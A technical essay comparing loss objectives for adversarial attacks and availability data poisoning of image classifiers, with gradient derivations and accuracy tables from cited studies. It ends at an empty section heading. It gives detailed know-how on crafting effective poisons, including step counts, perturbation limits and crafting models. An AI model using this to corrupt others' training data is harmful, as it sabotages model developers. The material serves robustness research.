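| Original Carlini-Wagner attack | Gap between the best rival logit and the target logit, minimised down to $-\kappa$ | No; uses a chosen wrong label | No fixed limit; distance is part of the objective | Adam on the $\tanh$ variable, with a search over $c$ | Once the target leads by $\kappa$, only shrinks the perturbation |
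| PGD with the margin objective | Gap between the best wrong logit and the true-class logit, maximised up to $\kappa$ | Yes; the targeted form uses a chosen wrong label instead | Fixed limit $\epsilon$ | Sign steps and projection, usually from a uniform random start | Fixed number of steps, but stops moving if the gap reaches $\kappa$; with no cap, keeps widening the gap |

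## What the gradients predict

Two PGD runs that share a network, perturbation limit, starting point and step size can differ only through the input gradient of the loss. The chain rule splits that gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}=J(x')^{\top}g,\qquad g_k=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z'_k}$$

Here $z'$ stands for the logits of the perturbed image $x'$. The Jacobian $J(x')$ is a table of how fast each logit changes with each pixel value. It depends on the network and the image but not on the loss. The logit gradient $g$ is a vector with one entry per class, which is the rate at which the loss rises with that class's logit. For a CIFAR-10 network the Jacobian has 30,720 entries and the logit gradient has ten, so at any given image, changing the loss changes only those ten numbers.

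### The three logit gradients

Let $p$ be the network's prediction for the clean image and $p'$ its prediction for the perturbed one. In terms of logits, cross-entropy is

$$-\log p'_y=-z'_y+\log\sum_j e^{z'_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z'_k$ is $p'_k$, and the first term contributes $-1$ for the true class. The logit gradient is therefore the perturbed prediction minus the one-hot label $e_y$, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

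$$g^{\text{CE}}=p'-e_y$$

For the KL objective, $\sum_k p_k\log p_k-\sum_k p_k\log p'_k$, only the second sum changes with $x'$. The same differentiation gives

$$g^{\text{KL}}=p'-p$$

The margin objective depends on two logits. If $i^*$ is the wrong class with the highest logit, then

$$g^{\text{margin}}=\begin{cases}e_{i^*}-e_y & \text{if } m(x')<\kappa\\ 0 & \text{if } m(x')\ge\kappa\end{cases}$$

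The entries of each loss gradient with respect to the logits sum to zero, so a step that raises the loss raises some logits relative to others. Cross-entropy lowers the true class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to its current probability. The KL objective raises the logits of classes that are now more probable than they were on the clean image and lowers the logits of those that are less probable. The margin objective raises the highest wrong-class logit, lowers the true class's logit and gives the other logits no weight.

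### A worked example

This example uses a network with three classes and an image of class 1. The clean logits are (2, 1, 0), which give softmax probabilities of about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Partway through the attack, the logits are (0, 3, 0) and the probabilities are about (0.045, 0.909, 0.045), so the network predicts class 2. The table gives each loss and its gradient with respect to the logits at that point. One row repeats the KL calculation for a network that is much more confident on the clean image, with clean logits of (8, 1, 0) and a true-class probability of 0.999.

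| Loss at perturbed logits (0, 3, 0) | Value | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.09 | −0.955 | 0.909 | 0.045 |
| KL, clean logits (2, 1, 0) | 1.53 | −0.620 | 0.665 | −0.045 |
| KL, clean logits (8, 1, 0) | 3.08 | −0.953 | 0.909 | 0.045 |
| Margin, no cap | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin, $\kappa=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $\kappa=0$, the margin gradient is zero because the network already misclassifies the image, but the cross-entropy and KL gradients are still nonzero. The nonzero gradients all point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between any two.

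With clean logits of (2, 1, 0), the cross-entropy and KL objectives push the class 3 logit in opposite directions. Cross-entropy raises it because class 3 is a wrong class. KL lowers it because the class's probability has fallen from 0.090 to 0.045, and raising the logit would bring the prediction back towards the clean one. This difference disappears when the network starts out confident, because class 3 then had almost no probability to lose.

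### KL as cross-entropy with a soft label

The second and third rows of the table differ only in the clean prediction, which matters so much because it replaces the one-hot label. Apart from the constant entropy term, the KL objective is cross-entropy with the clean prediction as a soft label.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove the same equivalence and derive the same logit gradient for a student network that learns to match a fixed teacher's predictions. When a poisoner crafts perturbations with TRADES, the frozen network's clean prediction replaces the teacher's. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) writes both losses as KL divergences, one measured from the label and the other from the clean prediction. The KL divergence from a one-hot label equals the cross-entropy because the label has zero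 entropy.

Subtracting one logit gradient from the other gives

$$g^{\text{CE}}-g^{\text{KL}}=p-e_y$$

The perturbed prediction cancels out, so however far the attack has moved the image, the two gradients differ by $1-p_y$ in the true-class entry and by the clean probabilities in the others. If the crafting model gave the clean image's true class a probability of 0.999, no entry differs by more than 0.001, whereas the largest entries of each gradient approach 1 in size once the network is confidently wrong about the perturbed image. For such images, PGD with cross-entropy and the inner step of TRADES are very nearly the same attack.

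Poisoners usually work with images that the crafting model classifies confidently. Fowl and colleagues, for example, perturb the images on which they trained their crafting model, and an ordinary network becomes highly confident about images it has fitted. The approximation is worse for a model whose training stopped early, or one trained with label smoothing, which replaces the one-hot label with softer targets. With ten classes and a common smoothing setting, the target for the true class is 0.91, so a perfectly fitted network would leave a difference of 0.09 between the gradients. Adversarial training also tends to produce less confident networks.

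The argument also requires the clean prediction to come first in the divergence. In the reverse order, the logit gradient is

$$g_k=p'_k\Big(\log\frac{p'_k}{p_k}-\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)\Big)$$

and the loss grows without bound as the clean prediction approaches certainty, because it divides by the tiny clean probabilities of the wrong classes. For the confident network in the table, the reversed divergence is 6.36, about twice the cross-entropy. A result for "TRADES" poisons crafted with the reversed order would therefore say less about how similar the standard objectives are.

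### The first steps under KL

At a clean image with logits (2, 1, 0), the logit gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) for cross-entropy and (−1, 1, 0) for the margin objective. The KL gradient is exactly zero, which is why Zhang, Xing and colleagues add a little noise before the first step.

The noise both starts the attack and influences its direction. It shifts the prediction slightly, and the KL gradient $p'-p$ then points further along the same shift. If the noise lowers the true class's probability, the attack proceeds much as it would with cross-entropy. But if the noise raises that probability, the true-class entry of the gradient is positive, and the first step makes the network *more* confident in the right answer. This still increases the divergence, because the more confident prediction also differs from the clean one.

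For a linear classifier with two classes, half of all random starts move the prediction toward the correct class, and PGD on the KL objective keeps pushing it that way. Networks with ten classes and nonlinear outputs should be less prone to this, because noise that lowers one wrong class will often raise another, and the KL divergence grows much faster in the direction of a mistake. Still, a few KL perturbations in a poisoned dataset could strengthen the correct prediction. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because the true-class entry of its logit gradient is never positive.

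Something similar happens during adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-100 classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones in some epochs. The paper attributes this to the network overfitting to the attack until its gradients no longer lead to harmful perturbations. A frozen crafting model cannot adapt in that way, but an objective without a label can still produce perturbations that help the network classify an image correctly, either through an unlucky starting point or because the network already misclassified the clean image.

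### Cross-entropy as a smoothed margin

The cross-entropy gradient also has a close relationship to the margin gradient. Dividing it by $1-p'_y$, the total probability of the wrong classes, gives

$$\frac{g^{\text{CE}}}{1-p'_y}=q-e_y,\qquad q_k=\frac{p'_k}{1-p'_y}\ \text{ for } k\ne y,\quad q_y=0$$

The vector $q$ divides a total weight of 1 among the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, while the margin objective puts all of that weight on the most probable wrong class. In the worked example, the rescaled cross-entropy gradient is (−1, 0.731, 0.269) at the clean image and (−1, 0.953, 0.047) at the perturbed one. It gets closer to the margin gradient, (−1, 1, 0), as class 2 becomes more probable relative to class 3.

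The rescaled vector is the exact gradient of a "soft" margin, which replaces the best wrong logit with a smooth maximum over all the wrong logits:

$$s(x')=\log\sum_{i\ne y}e^{z'_i}-z'_y$$

*MMA Training* (2018), a paper on training robust networks, adopts this soft version because the ordinary margin's gradient proved unstable. That gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one, and it uses no information from the other logits. With ten classes, the soft margin exceeds the ordinary one by at most $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

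Without a cap, cross-entropy and the margin objective should differ most near the start of an attack, when several wrong classes are about equally likely. The margin objective pushes the input toward whichever of these classes is slightly ahead, while cross-entropy pushes it toward all of them. Once one wrong class dominates, the two gradients point in almost the same direction, although the early steps may already have determined which class that is.

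With only two classes, there is only one wrong logit to raise, so cross-entropy and the uncapped margin both have logit gradients proportional to (−1, 1). KL does too whenever the true class has lost probability, and the three gradients then differ only in size.

### What sign steps remove and keep

PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit moves each pixel value by $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(J^\top g)$. Multiplying $g$ by any positive number leaves this step unchanged, so the factor $1-p'_y$, which makes the cross-entropy gradient tiny on a confidently classified image, has no effect. PGD with cross-entropy therefore takes the same steps as PGD with the soft margin, unless the gradient is too small for floating point to represent.

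The gradient magnitude that the sign discards can vary considerably. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the cross-entropy input gradient on images from a network's own training set in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*. It averaged 1.09 when the true class had a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, and 0.82 when that probability was between 0.98 and 0.99. Over the same range, $1-p'_y$ falls about fivefold, so changes in the Jacobian must offset much of that fall. Neither change affects how far the pixels move under sign steps.

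*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) argues that shrinking gradients limit targeted attacks with cross-entropy, because the logit gap stops growing once the target class is nearly certain, and proposes enlarging the gap directly. The shrinkage would matter for an optimiser whose steps scale with the gradient. Sign steps ignore the gradient's size, so a plateau in the gap would need another cause, such as reaching the perturbation limit. Class-targeted poisons made with sign steps should therefore lose little from using cross-entropy.

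Numerical rounding can break this argument. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true-class entry $p'_y-1$ rounds to zero once the true class leads by about 17 logits, and with more extreme logits the remaining entries can also round to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so pixels with zero gradient do not move. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated the problem on another group's CIFAR-10 network, which was built to resist attacks. Almost every entry of the input gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, made the same attack far more effective.

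*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers that decide whether a ballot image contains a mark. With two classes, the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin point in the same direction and differ only in size. Switching to a margin loss without $\kappa$ fixed the zero gradients. A poisoner with an extremely confident crafting model might need the same fix, and should check how many gradient entries are zero before blaming a weak result on the objective.

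A sign step keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, brighter or darker, and that direction depends on the relative sizes of the entries in $g$. Suppose brightening one pixel in the worked example lowers the true logit by 1, raises the class 2 logit by 2 and leaves class 3 unchanged. Multiplying these changes by the logit gradients and summing gives 2.77 for cross-entropy, 1.95 for KL with clean logits (2, 1, 0), and 3 for the uncapped margin. All three sums are positive, so the attacks brighten the pixel by the same amount.

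If brightening a different pixel raises the logits of classes 1 and 2 by 1 unit each and that of class 3 by 5, the gradient for that pixel is 0.18 for cross-entropy, −0.18 for KL and 0 for the margin. The cross-entropy attack therefore brightens the pixel, the KL attack darkens it and the margin attack leaves it unchanged. With the confident clean prediction, the KL gradient is 0.18, which again matches cross-entropy.

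Taking the sign can also magnify small differences between gradients. If a pixel's gradient is barely positive under one loss and barely negative under another, the pixel moves a full step in opposite directions under the two losses. Over 250 steps, these differences can lead two nearly identical objectives to quite different perturbations. Different random starts already have that effect under a single loss, so similar objectives need not produce perturbations that match pixel for pixel.

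### Two predictions for poisoning

The algebra describes how the attack behaves against a frozen crafting model. Applying it to a victim model also requires assuming that perturbations made in nearly the same way have nearly the same effect on training. The predictions below are therefore inferences that experiments on poisoned models could contradict.

**PGD and TRADES poisons should be similar when the crafting model has fitted the images well.** If only the loss changes, victim models trained on the two kinds of poison should differ in accuracy by about as much as victims of two PGD poisons made from different random starts. This applies when the clean prediction is the first argument of the KL divergence. The prediction becomes weaker as the crafting model's confidence falls, and it does not cover images that the model misclassifies. A large difference in accuracy when these conditions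 hold would suggest that the cause is either the early steps, where the KL objective has no label to use, or some sensitivity of victim training that can't be seen in the gradients.

**Margin poisons should depend on $\kappa$.** When the attack reaches its cap, the leading wrong class is $e^\kappa$ times as probable as the true class. That ratio is 1 for $\kappa=0$ and about 148 for $\kappa=5$. Poisons with a high $\kappa$ should behave much like PGD poisons, apart from any effects of choosing the wrong class early. Poisons with $\kappa=0$ should contain less of whatever PGD adds after the first misclassification.

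A less confident mistake by the crafting model probably means weaker poison, but the gradients alone cannot establish that. The low-loss perturbations of Huang and colleagues also poison models, so a confident mistake is not essential. Augmentation during crafting could reduce the effect of a low $\kappa$. If the attacker shifts or crops the image at random before each step, a perturbation that fools the network in one position may fail in the next, which makes the margin gradient nonzero again. Experiments that swap the crafting objective have measured a gap between PGD and Carlini-Wagner poisons, and $\kappa$ is one of the first settings to check when interpreting it.

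## Evidence from test-time attacks and adversarial training

Researchers have compared attack losses far more often on trained networks than on poisoned ones, partly because attacking a trained network takes little compute. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) reports that a 100-step attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about five minutes against a ResNet-18. Training the same network with the paper's own method, which was designed for speed, takes about two hours. A poisoning experiment needs at least one new training run for every loss it compares.

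### Margin and cross-entropy losses on robust networks

Around 2020, researchers wanted stronger attacks to test the many new defences, and changing the loss was easy to try. Sriramanan and colleagues did this in an ablation, which changes one component of an attack at a time. They attacked an existing WideResNet-34 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031 in every run. The table shows the network's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. With five restarts, an image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands PGD from all five random starting points.

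| Loss that PGD maximises | 100 steps, one run | 100 steps, five restarts | 10 steps, one run | 10 steps, five restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.61% | 55.27% | 56.70% | 56.31% |
| Margin between logits | 54.19% | 54.07% | 55.04% | 54.75% |
| Margin between probabilities | 53.94% | 53.80% | 54.87% | 54.68% |

In a single 100-step run, the logit margin fools the network on 142 more of the 10,000 images than cross-entropy does. Five restarts let cross-entropy fool it on only 34 more images, so an unlucky starting point doesn't explain the gap. The logit margin also fools the network on more images in 10 steps than cross-entropy does in 100.

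Sriramanan and colleagues think PGD misses some adversarial examples because its first steps may move towards a class whose boundary lies beyond the perturbation limit, even when another class's boundary lies within it. The cross-entropy and margin gradients also differ most in the early steps, which is consistent with this explanation, but the ablation doesn't test it directly.

The probability margin's slight lead over the logit margin reverses Carlini and Wagner's 2016 result, in which the probability version failed on more than half of their randomly chosen targets. They attacked ordinary networks, whose probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the gradients nearly vanish. Robust networks are less confident, and PGD's sign steps don't depend on the gradient's size. So a ranking of losses can depend on the network and the optimiser.

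Which loss gives the stronger attack also varies among robust networks. Sriramanan and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on ten of them with both cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), the rescaled version of the margin. DLR was stronger on seven, by up to 2.8 points. Cross-entropy was stronger on the other three, by up to 1.25 points, including one trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training.

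In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison using targeted attacks. They attacked seven robust CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of Auto-PGD, using cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner margin and DLR, with 20 random starts per image. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, the best of the three losses found 1.6% to 6.0% more adversarial examples than the worst, depending on the network.

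The margin objective usually ranked first, but not against a network from *MMA Training*. Per 10,000 attempts on that network, cross-entropy succeeded on an average of 243 images where the margin objective failed, and the margin objective succeeded on an average of 76 where cross-entropy failed.

Lin and colleagues traced some of the margin loss's failures to competing classes alternating as the highest logit. A targeted margin loss pushes down only the highest competing logit, so a second can overtake it. When the attack then pushes down the second, the first recovers. On the same network, the prediction returned to a single class at least ten times for 226 of 512 sampled images, at one or more perturbation limits. Their replacement loss adds up the amounts by which all competing logits exceed the target's, so the attack pushes them all down together. It found 0.6% to 4.5% more adversarial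 examples than the best of the older losses.

Attacks using one loss succeed on some images where attacks using the others fail, so evaluators often combine several. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and DLR, along with two attacks of other kinds, and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of the four works. A poisoner can't pool results this way, since each training image carries only one perturbation.

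### PGD evaluation in 2026

PGD with cross-entropy is still a common robustness test in 2026, and some recent work examines the attack's individual steps as well as its final score. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) recorded every step of 20-step attacks on a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. Durgule trained one version of the network on clean images and two others adversarially, with perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.2.

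| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, limit 0.1 | Under attack, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two robust networks have similar loss curves during attacks at a limit of 0.1, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. This is expected, because their accuracies at that limit are within about two points of each other. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is, because the networks' accuracies differ by 60 points at the larger limit, but the curves do not come from attacks at that limit.

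Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are more informative. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for one robust network and 0.20 for the other. PGD can therefore follow quite different paths when attacking two networks and still leave them with nearly the same accuracy.

The clean-trained network is the closest of the three to a typical crafting model, and it mostly fails after the first PGD step. The other 19 steps change the image but don't affect the test-time success rate. Durgule used only cross-entropy and one small architecture, so the study doesn't show whether those steps would change the image differently with other losses.

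### Adversarial training with all three objectives

One training experiment compares cross-entropy, margin and KL perturbations. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed MAIL, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to vulnerable images. In an appendix, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations from each objective. Their standard recipe takes 10 steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.

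They did this for two versions of MAIL. The first minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images alone, and the second minimises the TRADES loss, which also includes the clean images. The table gives average accuracies over five runs, with standard deviations below half a point.

| Training loss | Objective for perturbations | Clean images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
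| Cross-entropy | Margin | 81.84% | 65.55% | 37.20% |
| Cross-entropy | KL | 85.33% | 51.34% | 32.10% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 80.83% | 54.84% | 49.90% |
| TRADES | Margin | 80.33% | 57.55% | 50.20% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

In the first version, the network trained on margin perturbations has by far the highest accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy by another 28 points, to below that of the network trained on cross-entropy perturbations. Wang and colleagues suspect "obfuscated gradients" when they see a similar drop in a competing method, meaning that the network's gradients are misleading to attacks that rely on them, but the network isn't much more robust. The same explanation probably applies here.

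Under AutoAttack, the choice of objective makes a 12-point difference when the training loss is cross-entropy and only a 0.7-point difference when it is TRADES. Part of this contrast may come from how MAIL weights images. Before normalisation, the weight of an image is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(m_p-\beta)}}$$

where $m_p$ is the true class's probability minus the highest wrong-class probability on the perturbed image, $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight responds and $\beta$ sets where it changes. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in TRADES.

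The cross-entropy version uses $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=-0.5$, so an image that the network gets wrong with full confidence ($m_p=-1$) counts about 148 times as much as one on the decision boundary ($m_p=0$). The TRADES version uses $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$, which makes the ratio only about 1.8. Changing the objective therefore changes both the perturbations and the weights, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

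The poor AutoAttack result for KL perturbations in the first version may also have arisen because the KL objective doesn't use the true label. According to Gao and colleagues, TRADES maximizes the change in the predicted distribution rather than finding the most adversarial example. Early in training, when the network still misclassifies many images, KL perturbations can even help it classify them correctly. KL perturbations also gave the highest clean accuracy under both training losses, which would make sense if they were milder. The near-equality of KL and cross-entropy gradients isn't established for misclassified images, and MAIL's pseudocode also puts the perturbed prediction first in the divergence.

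The clean accuracies are the most relevant results for poisoning. The networks in the first three rows trained only on images perturbed at the limit that poisoners commonly use, yet they still classified 82% to 85% of clean test images correctly. All three sets of perturbations would therefore fail as availability poisoning. MAIL recomputes its perturbations throughout training, whereas poisons stay fixed, so its ranking of objectives may not carry over to poisoning.

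Sriramanan and colleagues also alternated a stronger attack with the usual KL step during TRADES training. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.75% to 49.62% for a ResNet-18 and from 53.18% to 53.32% for a WideResNet-34. So even in adversarial training, perturbations that work better at test time may barely change the resulting model.

### Test-time strength and poisoning strength

Researchers still sometimes choose poisons by their test-time strength. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (June 2026) described a detector for poisoned images in automatically collected training sets. To create test images for it, they looked for the "most effective method for generating poisoned data" by attacking ConvNeXT, a trained image classifier, on ten ImageNet classes.

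With perturbations limited to 0.1, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) lowered accuracy from nearly 100% to 91.16%, while PGD lowered it to 8.4%. Gupta and Passerone therefore used PGD to perturb their 13,000 images. That choice is reasonable for testing a detector that only has to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones. But the comparison didn't include a victim model, so it can't show that PGD images would do more damage than FGSM images as training data.

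A perturbation's success at test time can be an unreliable guide to how well it works as poison. Huang and colleagues found that their per-image PGD perturbations did little harm as poison, while their loss-minimising ones worked, even though these should have almost no success at test time.

A perturbation can fool the crafting model but fail to poison the victim model, because the victim doesn't inherit the crafting model's decision boundaries. Suppose a perturbation moves a picture of a dog into the crafting model's "cat" region. The victim starts from random weights, trains on the perturbed picture with the label "dog", and learns to classify it as a dog. If the perturbations on different dog pictures have nothing useful in common, the victim may simply learn what dogs look like. The poison works only if the victim learns something from the perturbations that misleads it on clean images,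 and crossing the crafting model's boundary doesn't guarantee that.

Test-time success is also a poor way to rank losses for poisoning, because poisoners usually craft perturbations on undefended networks. Sriramanan and colleagues found that seven steps of PGD reduced an undefended ResNet-18 from 92.3% accuracy to zero. When cross-entropy already fools the network on every image, no other loss can score higher. The differences of a few percent between losses come from robust networks, where attacks still fail on some images.

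Success rates also don't measure what happens after an image crosses the decision boundary. Lin and colleagues point out that because they stop each attack as soon as it succeeds, a margin loss capped at zero and an uncapped one behave identically in their untargeted tests. A poisoner who runs PGD for a fixed 250 steps would get different images from the two losses, so the confidence parameter $\kappa$ could matter a great deal for poisoning without changing the test-time success rate.

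## Experiments that change the objective used to craft poisons

Only one published experiment directly compares PGD and Carlini-Wagner for crafting availability poisons. Fowl and colleagues report it in an appendix to *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs and used it to craft several poisoned versions of the training set, each with a different attack but the same perturbation limit of 8/255. PGD took 250 steps. They then trained new victim networks of five architectures on each version for 100 epochs. The table gives the victims' accuracy on clean test images, so lower numbers mean stronger poisons.

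| Training data | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.24% | 94.56% | 94.68% | 94.90% | 92.31% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 10.98% | 6.25% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 59.82% | 48.40% | 19.25% | 43.40% | 45.62% |
| FGSM | 65.32% | 76.35% | 47.50% | 59.44% | 74.77% |
| Feature explosion | 82.41% | 83.26% | 78.53% | 81.83% | 82.30% |

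FGSM takes a single gradient-sign step on cross-entropy. Feature explosion maximises the Euclidean length of the crafting model's internal feature vectors and does not use the model's class scores.

The four attacks rank in the same order for every victim, and PGD is by far the most effective. Averaged over the five architectures, victims of PGD poisons reach 7.5% accuracy and victims of Carlini-Wagner poisons reach 43.3%. Fowl and colleagues remark that PGD also beats the other attacks at test time. In the test-time experiments on robust networks by Sriramanan and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, however, the margin objective mostly beat cross-entropy, though only by a few points, whereas it did much worse than cross-entropy here.

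GoogLeNet's accuracy rises by only 12 points when Carlini-Wagner replaces PGD, compared with 36 to 49 points for the other victims. Tests on GoogLeNet alone would have made the choice of objective look fairly unimportant. FGSM and feature explosion also damage GoogLeNet more than any other victim. It isn't unusually sensitive to weak poisons in general, though, because PGD poisons with half the perturbation limit leave it at 41.06% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18. Fowl and colleagues do not explain why GoogLeNet differs.

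### Which version of Carlini-Wagner this was

The experiment almost certainly ran PGD on the margin objective, although the main text of the paper refers to a Carlini-Wagner "attack", which could mean the original method with its distance penalty and Adam optimiser. A second table in the appendix repeats the same five accuracies under the name "CW loss". According to its caption, the poisons in that table come from PGD with data augmentation unless a row states otherwise, and all of them have a limit of 8/255, whereas the original attack has no such limit.

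This makes the comparison more informative, because a distance penalty can't be the reason for the weak Carlini-Wagner poisons.

The only description of the loss is in an earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons*, where Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) write that the attacker "aims to maximize the second highest logit" to cause misclassification. While the crafting model still classifies an image correctly, the second-highest logit belongs to the leading wrong class, so raising it helps the attack. Once the model misclassifies the image, the second-highest logit often belongs to the true class, and raising it would push the image back towards the correct answer. If the code instead maximised the gap between the second-highest logit and the true-class logit, that gap would be zero whenever the true class came second, and PGD would stop. Under either reading,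 many images would end up close to the decision boundary. However, the phrase may only be a loose summary of the usual margin, and the later paper leaves it out.

Neither paper gives a value for the confidence parameter $\kappa$. The README of the accompanying code repository, *adversarial poisons*, has commands for crafting untargeted and class-targeted PGD poisons but none for reproducing the Carlini-Wagner row.

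### What could explain the gap

A value of $\kappa=0$ could explain most of it. PGD would then largely stop changing an image once the crafting model misclassified it, which usually takes only a few steps on an undefended network. If PGD starts from random noise, much of the final perturbation could still be that noise. Fowl and colleagues found that random noise within the same limit was almost harmless as poison, leaving victim accuracy at 90.52%.

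The strength of the Carlini-Wagner poisons fits this explanation. For a ResNet-18 victim, cross-entropy gives 76.35% after one large step and 16.53% after 50 PGD steps. Carlini-Wagner gives 48.40%, which is between the two, as expected if the attack had effectively stopped early. For GoogLeNet, the Carlini-Wagner poisons are about as strong as those from 50 steps of PGD, at 19.25% and 18.51% respectively. However, anything that weakened the poisons could have produced intermediate results.

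The result is more surprising if $\kappa$ was large or the loss had no cap. The difference would then probably have to start in the early steps, where the two objectives could move the images of one class towards different wrong classes.

Fowl and colleagues suspect that poisoning is affected by which wrong classes the crafting model assigns to the perturbed images. On ImageNet, they saw untargeted attacks push images into relatively few classes. They suggest that the resulting perturbations do little to help the victim model distinguish its training classes, so it may not learn to use them. On CIFAR-10, they show that the wrong labels from one untargeted attack are well spread over the ten classes, and they consider this spread important for success. They don't show these labels for the Carlini-Wagner poisons, but counting how many images fall in each class would be an easy way to check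 whether the margin objective concentrated them.

The PGD poisons may also have benefited from selection. Some sets of untargeted poisons do much worse than others because the results depend heavily on the starting point. Fowl and colleagues state that their untargeted figures are for "one of our better performing poisoned datasets", and the README of *adversarial poisons* recommends a pair of random seeds that worked well. They don't report how much accuracy varied between sets, or whether they also picked a good set for Carlini-Wagner. If they selected only the PGD set, the gap would look larger than it is.

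The error bars in the paper probably don't cover this variation. For a ResNet-18 trained on the PGD poisons, they are only 0.17 points, which seems too small given the warning that some sets do much worse. They more likely measure how much results vary when victim models are trained repeatedly on the same poisoned images. The error bars for Carlini-Wagner are much larger, at 3.24 points for ResNet-18 and 4.87 for MobileNetV2. Something about the Carlini-Wagner poisons beyond their partial success makes the outcome of training less predictable. Weaker PGD poisons also succeed only partly, leaving a ResNet-18 at 40.14%, but their error bar is only 0.50 points.

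Restarts could widen the gap further. The crafting code can run the attack from several random starting points, and according to the README, using only one may weaken the poisons. If the code keeps the run with the highest loss, restarts help cross-entropy find stronger perturbations, but a margin capped at zero gives every successful run the same score. The paper doesn't give the number of restarts for each row.

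This implementation of the margin objective made much weaker poisons than cross-entropy did. It is unclear how much of the 42-point gap on ResNet-18 comes from the shape of the loss, since the cap, the choice of poisoned set and the number of restarts could all have contributed. Repeating the experiment with $\kappa=0$ and $\kappa=50$ would show how much the cap matters.

### Steps, perturbation limits and crafting models

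Fowl and colleagues also varied other parts of their recipe, which helps show how large the effect of the objective is. The next table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim after each change to the standard recipe.

| Change to the standard recipe | Victim accuracy |
|---|---|
| SignAdam instead of PGD | 6.17% |
| None (250 PGD steps, cross-entropy, limit 8/255, ResNet-18 crafting model) | 6.25% |
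| SignAdam, without augmentation | 6.96% |
| ResNet-50 crafting model | 9.71% |
| 100 steps | 9.87% |
| Small convolutional crafting model | 10.05% |
| MobileNetV2 crafting model | 12.42% |
| 50 steps | 16.53% |
| VGG19 crafting model | 18.53% |
| Limit of 4/255 | 40.14% |
| Margin objective | 48.40% |
| One FGSM step | 76.35% |
| Feature explosion objective | 83.26% |

SignAdam, which combines gradient signs with the Adam optimiser, gives almost the same result as PGD. Switching optimiser changes accuracy by about two points at most across the five victim architectures. Removing augmentation from the SignAdam recipe makes the poison less effective by between 0.7 and 1.4 points.

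The crafting model has a moderate effect, but matching it to the victim's architecture doesn't help, at least in these tests. A VGG19 victim reaches 20.88% accuracy on poisons from another VGG19 and 10.98% on poisons from a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 is the best crafting model for all five victims, although Fowl and colleagues describe its poisons as among their better sets. All of these crafting models were trained normally, and poisons from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 mostly fail.

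Halving the perturbation limit weakens the poisons nearly as much as changing the objective. For VGG19, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, margin poisons at the full limit are no stronger than cross-entropy poisons at half the limit. GoogLeNet is again the exception. Its margin poisons at the full limit are stronger, with 19.25% compared to 41.06% for cross-entropy at half the limit.

Feature explosion shows that a bad objective can make a poison almost ineffective. Under the same default recipe as the other loss comparisons, models trained on its poisons still have about 80% accuracy. Its perturbations change the crafting model's features without targeting any wrong class. Cross-entropy, KL and the margin objective all move the prediction towards other classes, so feature explosion's poor performance is weak evidence of how those three compare with one another.

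### Why 20 steps failed and 250 worked

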